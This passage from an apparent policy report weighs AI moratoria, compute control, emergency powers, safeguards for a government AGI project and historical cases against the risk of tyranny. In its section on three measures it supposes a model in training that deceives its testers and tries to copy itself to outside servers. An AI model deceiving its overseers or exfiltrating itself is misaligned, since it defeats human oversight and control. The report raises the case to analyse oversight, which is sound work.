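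Historians disagree about these explanations. Von Knebel rejects a related one, that rulers conceded the vote because they feared armed citizens. Gun ownership and democracy are only weakly correlated around the world. Libyans were fairly well armed under Muammar Gaddafi, but they needed NATO's air force to overthrow him.

People can also keep their rights after the bargain that produced them ends. Pensioners neither fight nor work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them. But pensioners' votes count because officials carry out election results, and a president who cancelled an election would have to worry about strikes and mutinies by people who do work and fight. Automation would remove this protection from everyone's rights at once. The timing is also bad, since by one measure von Knebel cites, 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and only about a fifth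 of democracies that start becoming more autocratic avoid breaking down.

### Repression tools in democracies

A democracy can acquire the tools of a police state long before it becomes one. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that governments use to watch, select or target people, and traces each from idea through purchase, testing and use to its present state.

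| Country | System | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Flock Safety cameras | Reading licence plates |
| Britain | Live facial recognition vans | Finding wanted people in public places |
| Netherlands | SlimmeCheck | Selecting welfare applications for investigation |
| Israel | Lavender | Marking suspected militants as targets |
| China | Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Flagging people in Xinjiang for the police |
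| Russia | Sfera | Recognising faces on the Moscow metro |

The researchers found the features that enable repression in democracies and autocracies alike, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between regime types. Agencies combined records that citizens had given them for other purposes. Systems recorded traits such as ethnicity that could single out a minority. Human reviewers were supposed to catch mistakes but often did not, and the law did little to deter misuse. Sania and colleagues also found that splitting a system between several agencies and contractors did not solve these problems, because each could blame the others.

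Six systems are too few to show how common these features are, especially since the researchers chose ones with enough public documentation in English. Systems with similar features can also have different results. Amsterdam tried SlimmeCheck on real welfare applications, found that it was biased, and abandoned it. Uyghurs in Xinjiang could not get rid of the Chinese platform, which helped the police decide whom to detain. For now, the main difference between the regimes is whether anyone can make the government stop using such a system. A government that gained the power to ignore courts and councils would already have much of the equipment in place.

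### Who would control the chips?

The long-run effects of an AI moratorium depend on who enforces it and how, though supporters sometimes describe it as a delay that hardly matters beside a large risk of extinction. An authority that controlled the world's supply of AI chips would have enormous power over medicine, business and defence, which increasingly depend on them. It could license chips to its friends, deny them to its opponents, and cite the danger of AI to justify secrecy. If its leaders used that power to entrench themselves, the moratorium would have caused an irrevocable disaster of its own.

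The danger is greatest when democracy is already weakening. A licensing office that seems safe under an independent judiciary and a watchful legislature may become a weapon once a president controls both. V-Dem found that checks on the American executive weakened sharply in 2025. Even people who think the danger from AI is severe therefore have reason to be cautious about giving that executive wide emergency control over computing.

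Inspectors of AI chips may have to look at what customers are doing, because the same chips can train a dangerous model, translate a novel or search for a new antibiotic. Advocates of control often compare the chips with uranium, which governments have monitored for decades. But uranium has few uses, so inspectors can watch the reactor and ignore everyone who uses its electricity.

According to an essay in New Humanist, a 2024 report that proposed worldwide oversight of computing power also warned that such oversight could "entrench authoritarian regimes". Peter Thiel called the proposal a blueprint for totalitarianism that might one day monitor every keystroke.

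### Thiel and the Antichrist

Thiel has developed this fear into a theory about the end of the world. In four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, he tried to identify the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who deceives and rules the world before Christ returns. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) recounts his argument from recordings. Thiel argues that people constantly hear that AI, nuclear war or climate change will destroy them. Someone then promises them "peace and safety", a phrase from one of St Paul's letters, in exchange for authority over the whole world. This produces a single state that halts science and that nobody can escape. Thiel called Bostrom, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

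Thiel does not think these legionnaires know what they are doing. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that in a later essay for the religious magazine *First Things*, Thiel and Sam Wolfe took their model of the Antichrist from a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. Solovyov's Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian who brings peace and wins almost everyone's gratitude before he demands their submission. He offers each branch of Christianity something it has always wanted, and most believers accept. He is exposed only when an elderly monk asks what he believes about Christ and he cannot answer.

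Without the prophecy, Thiel's argument is close to one Caplan made in 2008, that exaggerated fears of doomsday might become the excuse for a world government worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Solovyov adds the good psychological point that people might welcome such a government. But Thiel applies the idea much more widely than Caplan did. He lists tax treaties, financial sanctions and the SWIFT network that banks use for international payments among the features of the coming system. If these count as steps towards the Antichrist, so does almost any agreement between states, and the theory gives no way to distinguish a shared safety test from a world dictatorship.

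Thiel also has a great deal of money at stake. He was an early investor in many AI companies and co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis and surveillance software to governments. Lichtenberg remarks that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him, and that calling them servants of evil makes honest debate about any particular rule impossible. Thiel could still be right, so his conflict of interest is a reason to check his argument rather than dismiss it. The columnist Ross Douthat raised a more damaging objection when he suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might find Palantir useful, since a permanent tyranny would need surveillance software.

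Thiel does not favour clerical rule either. Reason reports that he fears a "caesaropapist" state, one that joins the powers of emperor and pope, and that he criticised the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule for dreaming of one. He hoped for more quarrels between Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, and the pope. In his Nashville lectures a year later, according to Tuddenham, he accused Leo XIV of taking up AI to distract people from the Church's child abuse scandals. He is also uneasy about the United States, which he described as the natural candidate both to become the world state and to hold it back.

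The biblical story of Babel is another warning against a single world power. All of humanity speaks one language and begins a tower to reach heaven, until God confuses their speech and scatters them. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* draws a political theory from the story. "Singleton" is Bostrom's word for a single authority, human or machine, at the top of the world order. The essay argues that factions cooperate when an outside enemy threatens them all, and that a singleton would have no outside enemy. Its armies, agencies and cities would compete for power until it lost both its unity and its original aims. The same would happen to a superintelligent AI, because it would need separate parts to do different jobs.

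If this is right, permanent tyranny is impossible, which is a real objection to Finnveden and his co-authors. The essay supports the claim with theorems showing that formal systems cannot fully predict or verify themselves. But a regime can last a very long time without proving that it will. Ancient Egypt went through civil wars and foreign conquests and still had pharaohs for most of three thousand years. If a world tyranny lasted that long, its eventual end would be little comfort to the people who lived under it.

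### A trade-off with illustrative figures

*Singleton*, an essay on world government, argues that a single government could reduce most of the large risks to humanity, but that a stable tyranny with modern surveillance would itself be one of them. Whether to form a world government therefore depends on how much it would reduce the other risks, how much it would increase the risk of permanent tyranny, and how bad each outcome would be.

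Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent under ordinary government and 6 per cent under concentrated power, but that concentrated power also adds a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. If the catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm and the tyranny as T, the expected harm is 10 units under ordinary government and 6 units plus 5 per cent of T under concentrated power. The two are equal when T is 80, so concentrating power reduces expected harm only if permanent tyranny is less than 80 per cent as bad as the catastrophe.

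The threshold equals the reduction in the risk of catastrophe divided by the added risk of tyranny, so modest differences in these figures can change it greatly.

| Case | Catastrophe risk, ordinary government | Catastrophe risk, concentrated power | Added risk of tyranny | Worth it if tyranny is less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10% | 6% | 5% | 80% as bad |
| Concentrated power works better | 10% | 3% | 5% | 140% as bad |
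| Concentrated power works worse | 10% | 8% | 5% | 40% as bad |
| AI is twice as dangerous | 20% | 12% | 5% | 160% as bad |
| Tyranny is less likely | 10% | 6% | 2% | 200% as bad |
| Tyranny is more likely | 10% | 6% | 10% | 40% as bad |

A threshold above 100 per cent means that the trade is worth making even if tyranny is somewhat worse than the catastrophe. Caplan's figures give a much lower threshold. If moving from many countries to one adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of tyranny, even a world government that removed the whole 10 per cent risk from AI would be worth having only if tyranny were less than 40 per cent as bad as the catastrophe. However, his figures cover a thousand years, and most people who worry about AI are thinking about the next few decades.

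Whether permanent tyranny would be worse than an AI catastrophe depends first on what the catastrophe is. If AI helped terrorists kill a sixth of humanity, the survivors could recover, and a tyranny that never ended might well be worse. Tyranny is harder to compare with extinction. Most people who live under dictators still value their lives, and a regime that fell after three centuries would leave people who could rebuild. But a government that could never fall might keep billions of people in misery for longer than human history so far, and some people would judge that worse than extinction.

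The risk of permanent tyranny also grows with the length of the emergency. If concentrated power has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of becoming permanent, the risk is about 5 per cent after ten years and about 22 per cent after fifty. If concentrated power still removes only 4 percentage points of catastrophe risk, the threshold falls from about 80 per cent to 18 per cent.

### Tyranny without restraint, and restraint without surveillance

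The starting figures also assume that tyranny is a danger only if governments act. An unrestrained race to superintelligence might end with one company or one president in control of it, and Torges's estimates of extreme power concentration suggest this is far from remote. Suppose the race has a 3 per cent chance of ending in permanent tyranny and concentrated power has a 5 per cent chance. The added risk is then only 2 percentage points, and the threshold rises to 200 per cent. If the race were more likely than concentrated power to end in tyranny, restraint would reduce both dangers and there would be no trade-off. This is a strong reply to Thiel, who treats regulation as the road to a world state but says much less about the people who would own a superintelligence.

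Torges attributes most of the risk to heads of government, so a strong government is not necessarily safe. The comparison supports rules that limit what anyone, including the government, may build.

Limits on AI also need not involve watching everybody, as Bostrom's neck-worn cameras would. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others argued in *Science* in 2024 that the closest scrutiny should go to the few most powerful systems, which developers train on billion-dollar supercomputers, while governments protect low-risk uses and research, according to New Humanist. A few hundred large data centres could contain most of the relevant chips. Inspectors could concentrate on those sites without monitoring people who use chatbots at home.

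Keeping the limits that narrow is difficult. Inspectors could avoid reading customers' work by capping the size of any single computing job, but the cap would also block some useful research. Training also takes less computing as methods improve. If the computing needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, which a university department could own. Governments would then have to let the limit lapse or inspect far more people's machines, unless they had also slowed the research that makes training more efficient.

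## When emergency powers are legitimate

A democracy could use temporary powers as strong as a dictator's to try to stop a dangerous AI project. In a crisis, the Roman Republic appointed a dictator whose powers expired after six months, and for centuries most dictators left on time or early. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

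Ross Mittiga has given the fullest recent defence of a democracy's right to use emergency powers. He wrote about climate change, but his reasoning applies to any threat to a whole population's safety.

### Mittiga's argument

*Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga, 2021) starts from two rival accounts of what makes a government legitimate. Thomas Hobbes thought it was enough for a government to keep the peace and protect its subjects. Most theorists now ask for more, such as free elections, consent or respect for basic rights. Mittiga thinks these accounts describe two levels of legitimacy. Foundational legitimacy requires a government to meet its citizens' essential safety needs, including food, water, shelter and protection from avoidable catastrophes. The government must also be able to keep meeting those needs, so it can lack foundational legitimacy today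 if it is unprepared for a foreseeable threat. Contingent legitimacy requires a government to use its power in ways that are acceptable, in principle, to everyone subject to it.

Mittiga calls the second level contingent because its standards change. In the seventeenth century Robert Filmer argued that kings ruled by descent from Adam, and a person's lineage and religion mattered far more than consent. People also accept exceptions to their own standards. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, during the American Civil War. Many democracies restricted movement and delayed elections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and often their citizens still saw them as having basic legitimacy.

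In normal times a government can satisfy both levels of legitimacy at once. In an emergency, a right or a democratic procedure may prevent it from protecting people, and Mittiga argues that the government may then relax or suspend that right or procedure, because safety takes priority. He follows Aristotle, who said that political society exists first so that people can live, and then so that they can live well. A state whose citizens are dead or starving cannot hold elections or protect rights for long. Mittiga calls such emergency powers authoritarian, but he applies the word to measures as well as regimes, so a democracy can use them without becoming an authoritarian government.

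He suggests three conditions, adapted from theories of just war and political violence:

- Necessity: no other viable option can deal with the crisis at the speed or scale required.
- Success: the powers have a reasonable chance of overcoming the crisis.
- Proportionality: the government uses them only as far as the crisis requires, and only in the areas of life it affects.

Emergency powers are also illegitimate when the government itself is the source of the danger. In 2019 Chile's government sent militarised police against students protesting about metro fares, then imposed curfews and sent in the army when the protests grew. Mittiga considers these measures illegitimate because the government's force was the main threat to public safety and the government could have negotiated. If a president cited the danger of AI to silence critics of the government's AI project, that use of emergency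 powers would be illegitimate for the same reason.

Mittiga denies that good policy alone can make a fully authoritarian regime such as China's legitimate, however admirable its commitment to climate action. He argues that safety is necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy as long as a state can preserve democratic institutions in at least some areas. He allows that this might change decades from now, if completely abandoning liberal democracy became the only way to prevent collapse. He offers the argument as a warning to act early, much as Jonas did when he explained his remark about tyranny.

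The argument also applies to democracies. If experts are right that advanced AI carries a 5 per cent chance of human extinction, a government that lets companies build it may lack foundational legitimacy, even if its elections are fair.

But whether 5 per cent is too much is a political question. Brinkmann (2025), in *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, a review of Mittiga's 2024 book of that name, points out that every society lives with some crime, disorder and risk. How much citizens will accept seems to be a matter of contingent legitimacy, so foundational legitimacy cannot be settled first. Brinkmann thinks Mittiga's reasoning works best when the threat is extreme. A patient who will soon die without a radical change has far less to weigh up than one who faces a somewhat worse life. On this view, the risk of extinction might justify emergency powers over AI, but lost jobs or deepfakes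 would not.

Brinkmann also mentions Bangladesh, whose government may want to protect its people from climate change but lacks the power. Mittiga's definition seems to make that government illegitimate because of a threat it did little to cause. With superintelligence, almost every government would be in Bangladesh's position, since few besides the American and Chinese governments could stop the leading developers.

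### The dispute in the Journal of Democracy

In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, published in the *Journal of Democracy* in January 2025, Nomi Claire Lazar, a scholar of emergency powers, and Jeremy Wallace, who studies Chinese politics, attacked Mittiga's argument. They accept emergency powers only when a situation is urgent and dangerous, so that the government has to respond, and also sudden and temporary, so that ordinary legislation is impossible or inappropriate. Climate change is urgent and dangerous, but they think it fails the second part of this test because "there is time to make laws."

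Lazar and Wallace also distinguish a crisis from an emergency. Anyone can call something a crisis, but an emergency exists in law only after the proper authority has declared one and met specific legal criteria. They compare a crisis to a declaration of love and an emergency to a marriage contract, because only the contract changes what people may legally do. By late 2024, 2,364 governments at various levels had declared climate emergencies, but Lazar and Wallace regard these declarations as mostly symbolic.

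Lazar and Wallace's main accusation is that people who want emergency powers for the climate really think democracy is unwilling to act, not unable to, and want to bypass the voters. They warn that using emergency powers to get around ordinary politics leaves a dangerous power ready for whoever takes office next. They cite the Weimar Republic, where leaders frustrated with democratic failures repeatedly governed by emergency decree. Rule by decree had come to seem normal by February 1933, when the Nazis obtained a decree suspending civil liberties after the Reichstag fire.

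Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, replied that nobody disputes that emergency powers must be necessary, and that he had drawn his limits on those powers from Lazar's own earlier work. But he disputed the requirement that emergencies be sudden and temporary. Suppose scientists discover an asteroid that is likely, though not certain, to hit the Earth by the end of the century, and only sweeping measures that start immediately and last for decades can prevent a catastrophe. The threat is not sudden and the measures are not temporary, but Mittiga would still call it an emergency that could justify special legal powers.

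The asteroid is a good example of a slow threat that calls for drastic action now, but it does not show that the action has to bypass a legislature. A legislature could requisition rocket factories by statute within weeks and still have decades to spare. Emergency powers would be necessary only if the legislature refused to act, and Lazar and Wallace object to using them in that case. Mittiga raised this case in 2021, when he asked what should happen if a majority voted to do nothing about an existential threat.

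It is hard to say whether emergency powers are legitimate when a majority has voted to accept a danger from AI. The majority has no obvious right to risk the lives of children and foreigners, who have no vote. But if losing a vote were enough to justify emergency powers, any leader convinced of a danger could claim them, even a mistaken one.

Mittiga and his critics also disagreed about the historical question of which regimes have done more to cut emissions. They were closer on reform. Mittiga rejected the choice between Western democracy as it is and a regime like China's. He called for protest movements and for citizens' assemblies with legal authority, a politics that might be "more democratic and more authoritarian" at once. In their final response, *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), Lazar and Wallace denied that they had attacked a position nobody holds or that they were defending the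 institutional status quo. They counted flexibility among the strengths of democratic institutions.

Lazar later expanded on her view of necessity on the People Power Politics Podcast. She said that an emergency power must be the only thing that could do the job, and that it must be plausible that it would. One country's turn to authoritarian climate policy would achieve little, because the problem is global. She also warned of a "temporal fallacy", in which people choose a system of government because it can solve one pressing problem and forget how it will perform over the following decades. In a later article on Mittiga's book, Lazar concluded that his claims "fail every step of a necessity test". But Mittiga, as Brinkmann notes, takes no position on whether authoritarian measures are in fact the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Lazar's criticism is therefore strongest against anyone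 who uses his argument to demand such measures now.

AI only partly meets the test of suddenness. Companies have improved their models over several years, with plenty of public warning, so legislators have had time to make laws. But a particular system could escape its developers or help someone make a weapon within days. The test therefore has to be applied to each measure separately rather than to AI as a whole.

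### Who decides that an emergency exists

The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt argued in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, meaning the moment at which the state suspends its laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* (2010), he reasoned that legal rules work only in a reasonably normal society, and that nobody can predict every emergency or the means it will require. He concluded that the law can at most name the person who decides. He thought even that was unnecessary, because anyone who can in fact suspend the law and restore order is sovereign, whatever the constitution says.

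But a constitution can do more than Schmitt acknowledged. It can establish who may declare an emergency, who has to approve it and when it ends, without predicting the next one. Many democracies have laws even though nobody in them has the power to suspend the entire legal order. In a divided society, a ruler who decides what counts as normal will have to side with one group against another, probably by force. Schmitt joined the Nazis after they took power, and he defended Hitler's killing of political opponents.

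Carl Schmitt's distinction between two kinds of dictator is still useful. A Roman dictator held delegated power for a limited time to defend an existing constitution. A "sovereign dictator" sets the constitution aside and creates a new one in the name of the people. A president who halts an AI project but leaves Congress and the courts alone resembles the Roman dictator, while one who announces that AI has made elections obsolete is claiming the power of a sovereign dictator.

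Lazar and Wallace answer Schmitt by dividing the decision. The executive may have to act first, but the legislature normally has to consent, courts can review what the executive did, and voters eventually judge it. Mittiga objects that this roughly reverses Schmitt's view. Schmitt identified the proper authority by its power to declare an emergency, whereas Lazar and Wallace identify an emergency by a proper authority's declaration. Mittiga asks why, in that case, the climate declarations of eighteen national governments do not count. His objection is only partly fair, because Lazar and Wallace also require necessity, which a court can examine. But they say little about who the proper authority is when the industry causing the danger has captured the government.

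AI also poses a problem of evidence, because proof that a model is dangerous may exist only on its developer's computers, and judges and legislators could not interpret it without help. If the company and the president's staff are the only people who understand it, review by the other branches will be a formality. One solution is for independent inspectors to establish the facts, the executive to act on them, and the legislature to decide whether the measures continue.

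### Three measures against dangerous AI

A statute capping the computing power used to train a single model hardly counts as an emergency measure. The legislature would debate it, courts could review it, and a later majority could repeal it. Lazar and Wallace's objections would not apply. The cap would restrict property and research, but governments already restrict both when they license reactors and medicines.

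The cap might still fail the condition of success. If the computing needed to train a dangerous model halved every year, a cap set just below today's requirement would be ten times too high after about three years and four months, unless the law let a regulator lower it. Success also depends on foreign developers. They are a smaller obstacle for AI than foreign polluters are for climate change, because one country's law would bind most of the leading AI companies, though not their Chinese competitors. Whether the cap is proportionate depends on how many universities, hospitals and small firms need to train models above it. Few do today, but the number would grow each time the regulator lowered the cap.

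An executive order halting one training run for 90 days is much closer to what emergency powers are for. Suppose inspectors report that a model in training has deceived its testers and tried to copy itself to outside servers, and that the company plans to continue training it. Congress will not pass a law in time, so the order is necessary if the company refuses to pause, no regulator already has the power to stop the run, and no court can issue an injunction soon enough. The order has a reasonable chance of success if the model is still inside the data centre and engineers can use the 90 days to find the fault. It has little chance if a copy is already on outside servers, or if a rival is about to finish a similar model that the order doesn't cover. The order is proportionate if it stops that run without restricting the company's other products.

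The same order would be illegitimate if the president issued it against a company that had criticised the government, without independent evidence. It would also be illegitimate if the president renewed it every quarter for five years, because Congress would have had ample time to legislate.

American law may already allow much more than this. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and services for national defence. A president might use it to take over the supply of computing, which would in effect ban frontier training outside a government project. Lawyers dispute whether that is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Such a takeover would be hard to justify as a response to one faulty model. Wallace warned on the podcast that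 leaders with different priorities can stretch the language of emergency, citing President Trump's talk of an energy emergency. A president who could declare an emergency to stop a training run could also declare one to rush through power stations for data centres.

Suspending elections would almost never be a legitimate use of emergency powers. It is unnecessary, because inspectors can shut down a data centre while people vote. The most likely motive would be fear that voters would elect a government that wanted to lift the restrictions, and Lazar and Wallace say that a refusal by voters cannot justify emergency powers. Success is also doubtful, since rulers who face no election have less reason to admit that their policy is failing. The measure would be disproportionate too, because the government would no longer answer to voters on AI, taxes, schools or war, and it could lead to lock-in.

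A short postponement of an election might be acceptable in rare cases. If an AI-assisted attack destroyed the electoral rolls a week before polling day, and officials could not prepare paper copies in time, the legislature could reasonably postpone the vote by a month. Britain's Parliament went further during the Second World War and extended its own term by a year at a time, while the main parties governed together. It held an election in July 1945, before the war with Japan was over, and the voters removed Winston Churchill. Lincoln went ahead with the 1864 presidential election during a civil war, even though he had expected that summer to be voted out. A government that said it could not hold elections because of AI would have to explain why its situation was worse than Lincoln's.

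### How governments have used emergency powers

States of emergency are common. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that about 90 per cent of constitutions provide for them. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 governments declared health emergencies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 emergency declarations and identified 115 as unlawful, or about 13 per cent. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second legislative chamber had to approve them, perhaps because leaders are more tempted to skip a harder procedure. The figure leaves out lawful abuse, which can be worse, as when emergency powers granted by the Weimar constitution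 helped to destroy it.

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 in *Autocratization by Decree* and found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so a 4 per cent chance of eroding in an ordinary year, for example, would rise to 7 per cent. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 per cent and compared a state of emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness as well as something that makes it worse. War and unrest can lead a government to declare an emergency and also weaken democracy directly, so emergency powers may not be responsible for the whole increase.

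Temporary powers can have permanent effects. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, in 2018 and 2019 India's government used emergency measures and then a constitutional change to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. The government also issued so many presidential orders that the institute describes the result as undeclared rule by executive decree.

Some states of emergency last for decades. The United States has been under one because of terrorism since 2001, as Mittiga points out. President Carter declared another in November 1979, when Iranian students held American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but later presidents kept renewing the emergency for more than four decades. Under American law, the president can renew an emergency each year by giving notice. Congress can vote to end it, but the president can veto the vote, so ending it may take two-thirds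 of both houses.

### Expiry and renewal

The obvious remedy is to make emergency powers expire unless the legislature votes to keep them. Fewer than 19 per cent of the constitutions surveyed in 1979 set a time limit and required legislative approval for an extension. By 2017 the share had risen to 35.9 per cent, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. Only 15 per cent of emergency provisions in 2017 stopped the executive from dissolving the legislature during an emergency.

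The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule, the "supermajoritarian escalator", under which the majority needed to continue an emergency grows with time. Suppose the US House of Representatives needs a simple majority for the first 90 days, then 60 per cent, then 70 and finally 80. At the last stage, 88 of its 435 members could end the emergency. The rule protects very well against a president who wants to stay in control, but poorly against AI companies, which could restart a dangerous project by winning over only 88 members.

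A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a fixed date, can undermine a lasting limit on AI because opponents can end the limit by delaying the renewal vote, without having to repeal it. It therefore makes sense for an executive's emergency orders to expire early, and for any lasting restriction to be put into an ordinary statute that stays in force until a majority repeals it. The emergency order then has to last only until the legislature has had time to decide.

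Governments can also settle much of this before an emergency begins. Lazar and Wallace praise a new law in British Columbia, which followed a confrontation between the authorities and the Tsilhqot'in Nation over a wildfire evacuation. Under it, the province, municipalities and indigenous nations agree in advance who will do what, and rehearse the plan. A First Nation might manage fires on its own land, for example, while the province moves supplies. The arrangement is largely untested. For AI, a similar plan could establish who may enter a data centre, who may cut its power, and which hospitals they must warn beforehand.

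### Independent regulators

A legislature cannot rewrite a compute cap every time researchers find a better training method. It could instead set the acceptable level of risk and let a regulator adjust the technical limits, inspect data centres and order short halts. In Dahl's terms, the legislature would be delegating authority rather than giving it away, because it could still change the regulator's powers or overrule its decisions.

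Independence usually means that a regulator's members serve fixed terms and the government cannot dismiss them merely for an unwelcome decision. This protection can fail, as it did in June 2025, when President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause. A regulator as poorly funded as the federal centre that tests AI models could not compete with AI companies for staff. Employees who hope for a job in the industry may also be reluctant to offend it. Fees from licensed developers could pay for better salaries, but would not remove the temptation to please a future employer.

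In 2021, Mittiga imagined a "Supreme Court of Climate Experts" that could strike down legislation. He presented this as one way standards of legitimacy might develop, and later rejected Lazar and Wallace's claim that he wanted rule by experts. Dahl's objection to guardianship would also apply to a similar court for AI, because it would let experts decide how much risk other people should bear.

### Citizens' assemblies

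A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence on an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Its members have no donors and no campaign to run, which should make them harder for AI companies to influence than legislators. It could help set an acceptable level of risk for AI, much as Dahl wanted randomly chosen citizens to study nuclear weapons.

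In Ireland, a citizens' assembly of 99 people considered the constitutional ban on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended removing it. Voters agreed in a 2018 referendum, by about two to one. In France, an assembly of 150 citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate change. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them.

The French case helps explain why Mittiga wants assemblies to have legal authority. But voters cannot remove people chosen by lot, so an assembly that could impose binding rules would not be subject to the control that defines democracy in this report. The Irish method avoids this problem by letting all voters make the final decision, though it would be too slow to stop a training run that had to be halted within days. An assembly is better suited to the questions a legislature faces after a halt, such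 as whether to make it permanent and what evidence of safety would end it.

### A single government project

In the most extreme case, the US government would take over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas of thought. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether it should, but offers a seven-part proposal for making such a project safer. Several parts would help control any emergency power over AI.

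The most important safeguard is a board of technical experts. Congress would give it legal authority to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. At each checkpoint, the project would have to make a positive case that the next step was safe. Both senior leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause.

Staff would report on a model's capabilities at regular intervals, whenever it showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever effective compute (a measure that includes improvements in training methods) grew by a set factor. In 2025 OpenAI's rules required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, the doubling rule would require six rounds of tests and the sixfold rule only two.

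Urgent warnings need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies introduced for urgent threats. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees who disagreed with their managers could file a formal dissent through a representative to keep their names secret, and the project would have to resolve the complaint. Internal auditors would check how the project handled risk, while a separate team estimated the chance of catastrophe.

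A geopolitics division would track rival countries and plan for events such as the theft of a model or an attempt to seize power from inside the project. Another group would develop ways to verify compliance with international limits on AI. The board would also limit how much authority AI systems have over the project's research.

These safeguards are better suited to preventing an accident than a coup. They would bring bad news quickly to the project's leaders, who include officials of the executive branch, but those leaders might be the people trying to seize power. The project's likely purpose would also make it harder for the board to order a pause, since its members would be told that China was about to overtake them. Congress could strengthen the board with fixed terms, its own inspectors and a right to report directly to legislators. Without those protections, a president who wanted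 the project to continue could replace the members who voted to stop it.

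## How autocracies and democracies handled earlier dangerous technologies

Elected and unelected governments have had to decide how far to restrict germ weapons, nuclear reactors and the editing of human embryos. Researchers have also compared how well each kind of government dealt with climate change and COVID-19.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons. The United States had been developing them since 1943, and the army had stocks of anthrax and other agents. Nixon said in his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that he had just met congressional leaders and that the National Security Council had met on the subject a week earlier. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years and limited its research to defence.

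The Soviet Union already had weapons made from natural germs when its leadership decided to make deadlier ones by genetic engineering. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates this decision to between 1969 and 1971. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but it went on expanding the programme in secret, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. According to Zilinskas, this became by far the largest biological weapons programme in the world. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to it and admitted in 1992 that it had violated the treaty, but under Vladimir Putin Russian officials went back to calling it defensive.

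Zilinskas gives the chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov much of the responsibility for the programme. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, and they barred biologists from teaching it until 1964. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He supposedly said that the Party's leaders would not pay for ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon. Zilinskas cannot vouch for the remark, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and a co-author interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the programme's most influential advocate.

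Rulers who faced no voters were still open to lobbying. The Soviet government had also shown that it could hold back a whole field of science, but it did so because of a false theory. When it changed its mind, it directed much of the revived field toward weapons.

Nixon's decision is weaker evidence for democracy than it first appears. His advisers thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and worried that poorer countries would copy them, so he gave up something the military could easily spare. Congress did not vote on the decision, and a dictator could have given the same order. But Nixon was also responding to public criticism, which had grown since March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground for chemical weapons in Utah. The Soviet leaders may have acted partly out of fear that the United States had never really stopped its own program. The Federation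 of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes an American campaign that may have strengthened that belief.

The US and Soviet governments both hid biological weapons work from their citizens. In 1950 the US Navy sprayed bacteria it thought harmless over San Francisco to see how they would spread, and the public did not find out until 1976. The CIA kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against President Nixon's orders, until a Senate committee exposed it in 1975. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Soviet Union had no equivalent of the Senate committee to contradict them.

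### Reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. Almost all the radioactive material stayed inside the building. The company running the plant played down the accident at first, but reporters arrived within hours, and a commission appointed by President Carter published a scathing report seven months later.

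The commission found that the same kind of valve had stuck at a similar reactor in Ohio 18 months earlier. An engineer had warned that operators might respond wrongly, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. A free press had not helped, because no journalist knew of the problem. After the accident, regulators demanded better training and control rooms, and the nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

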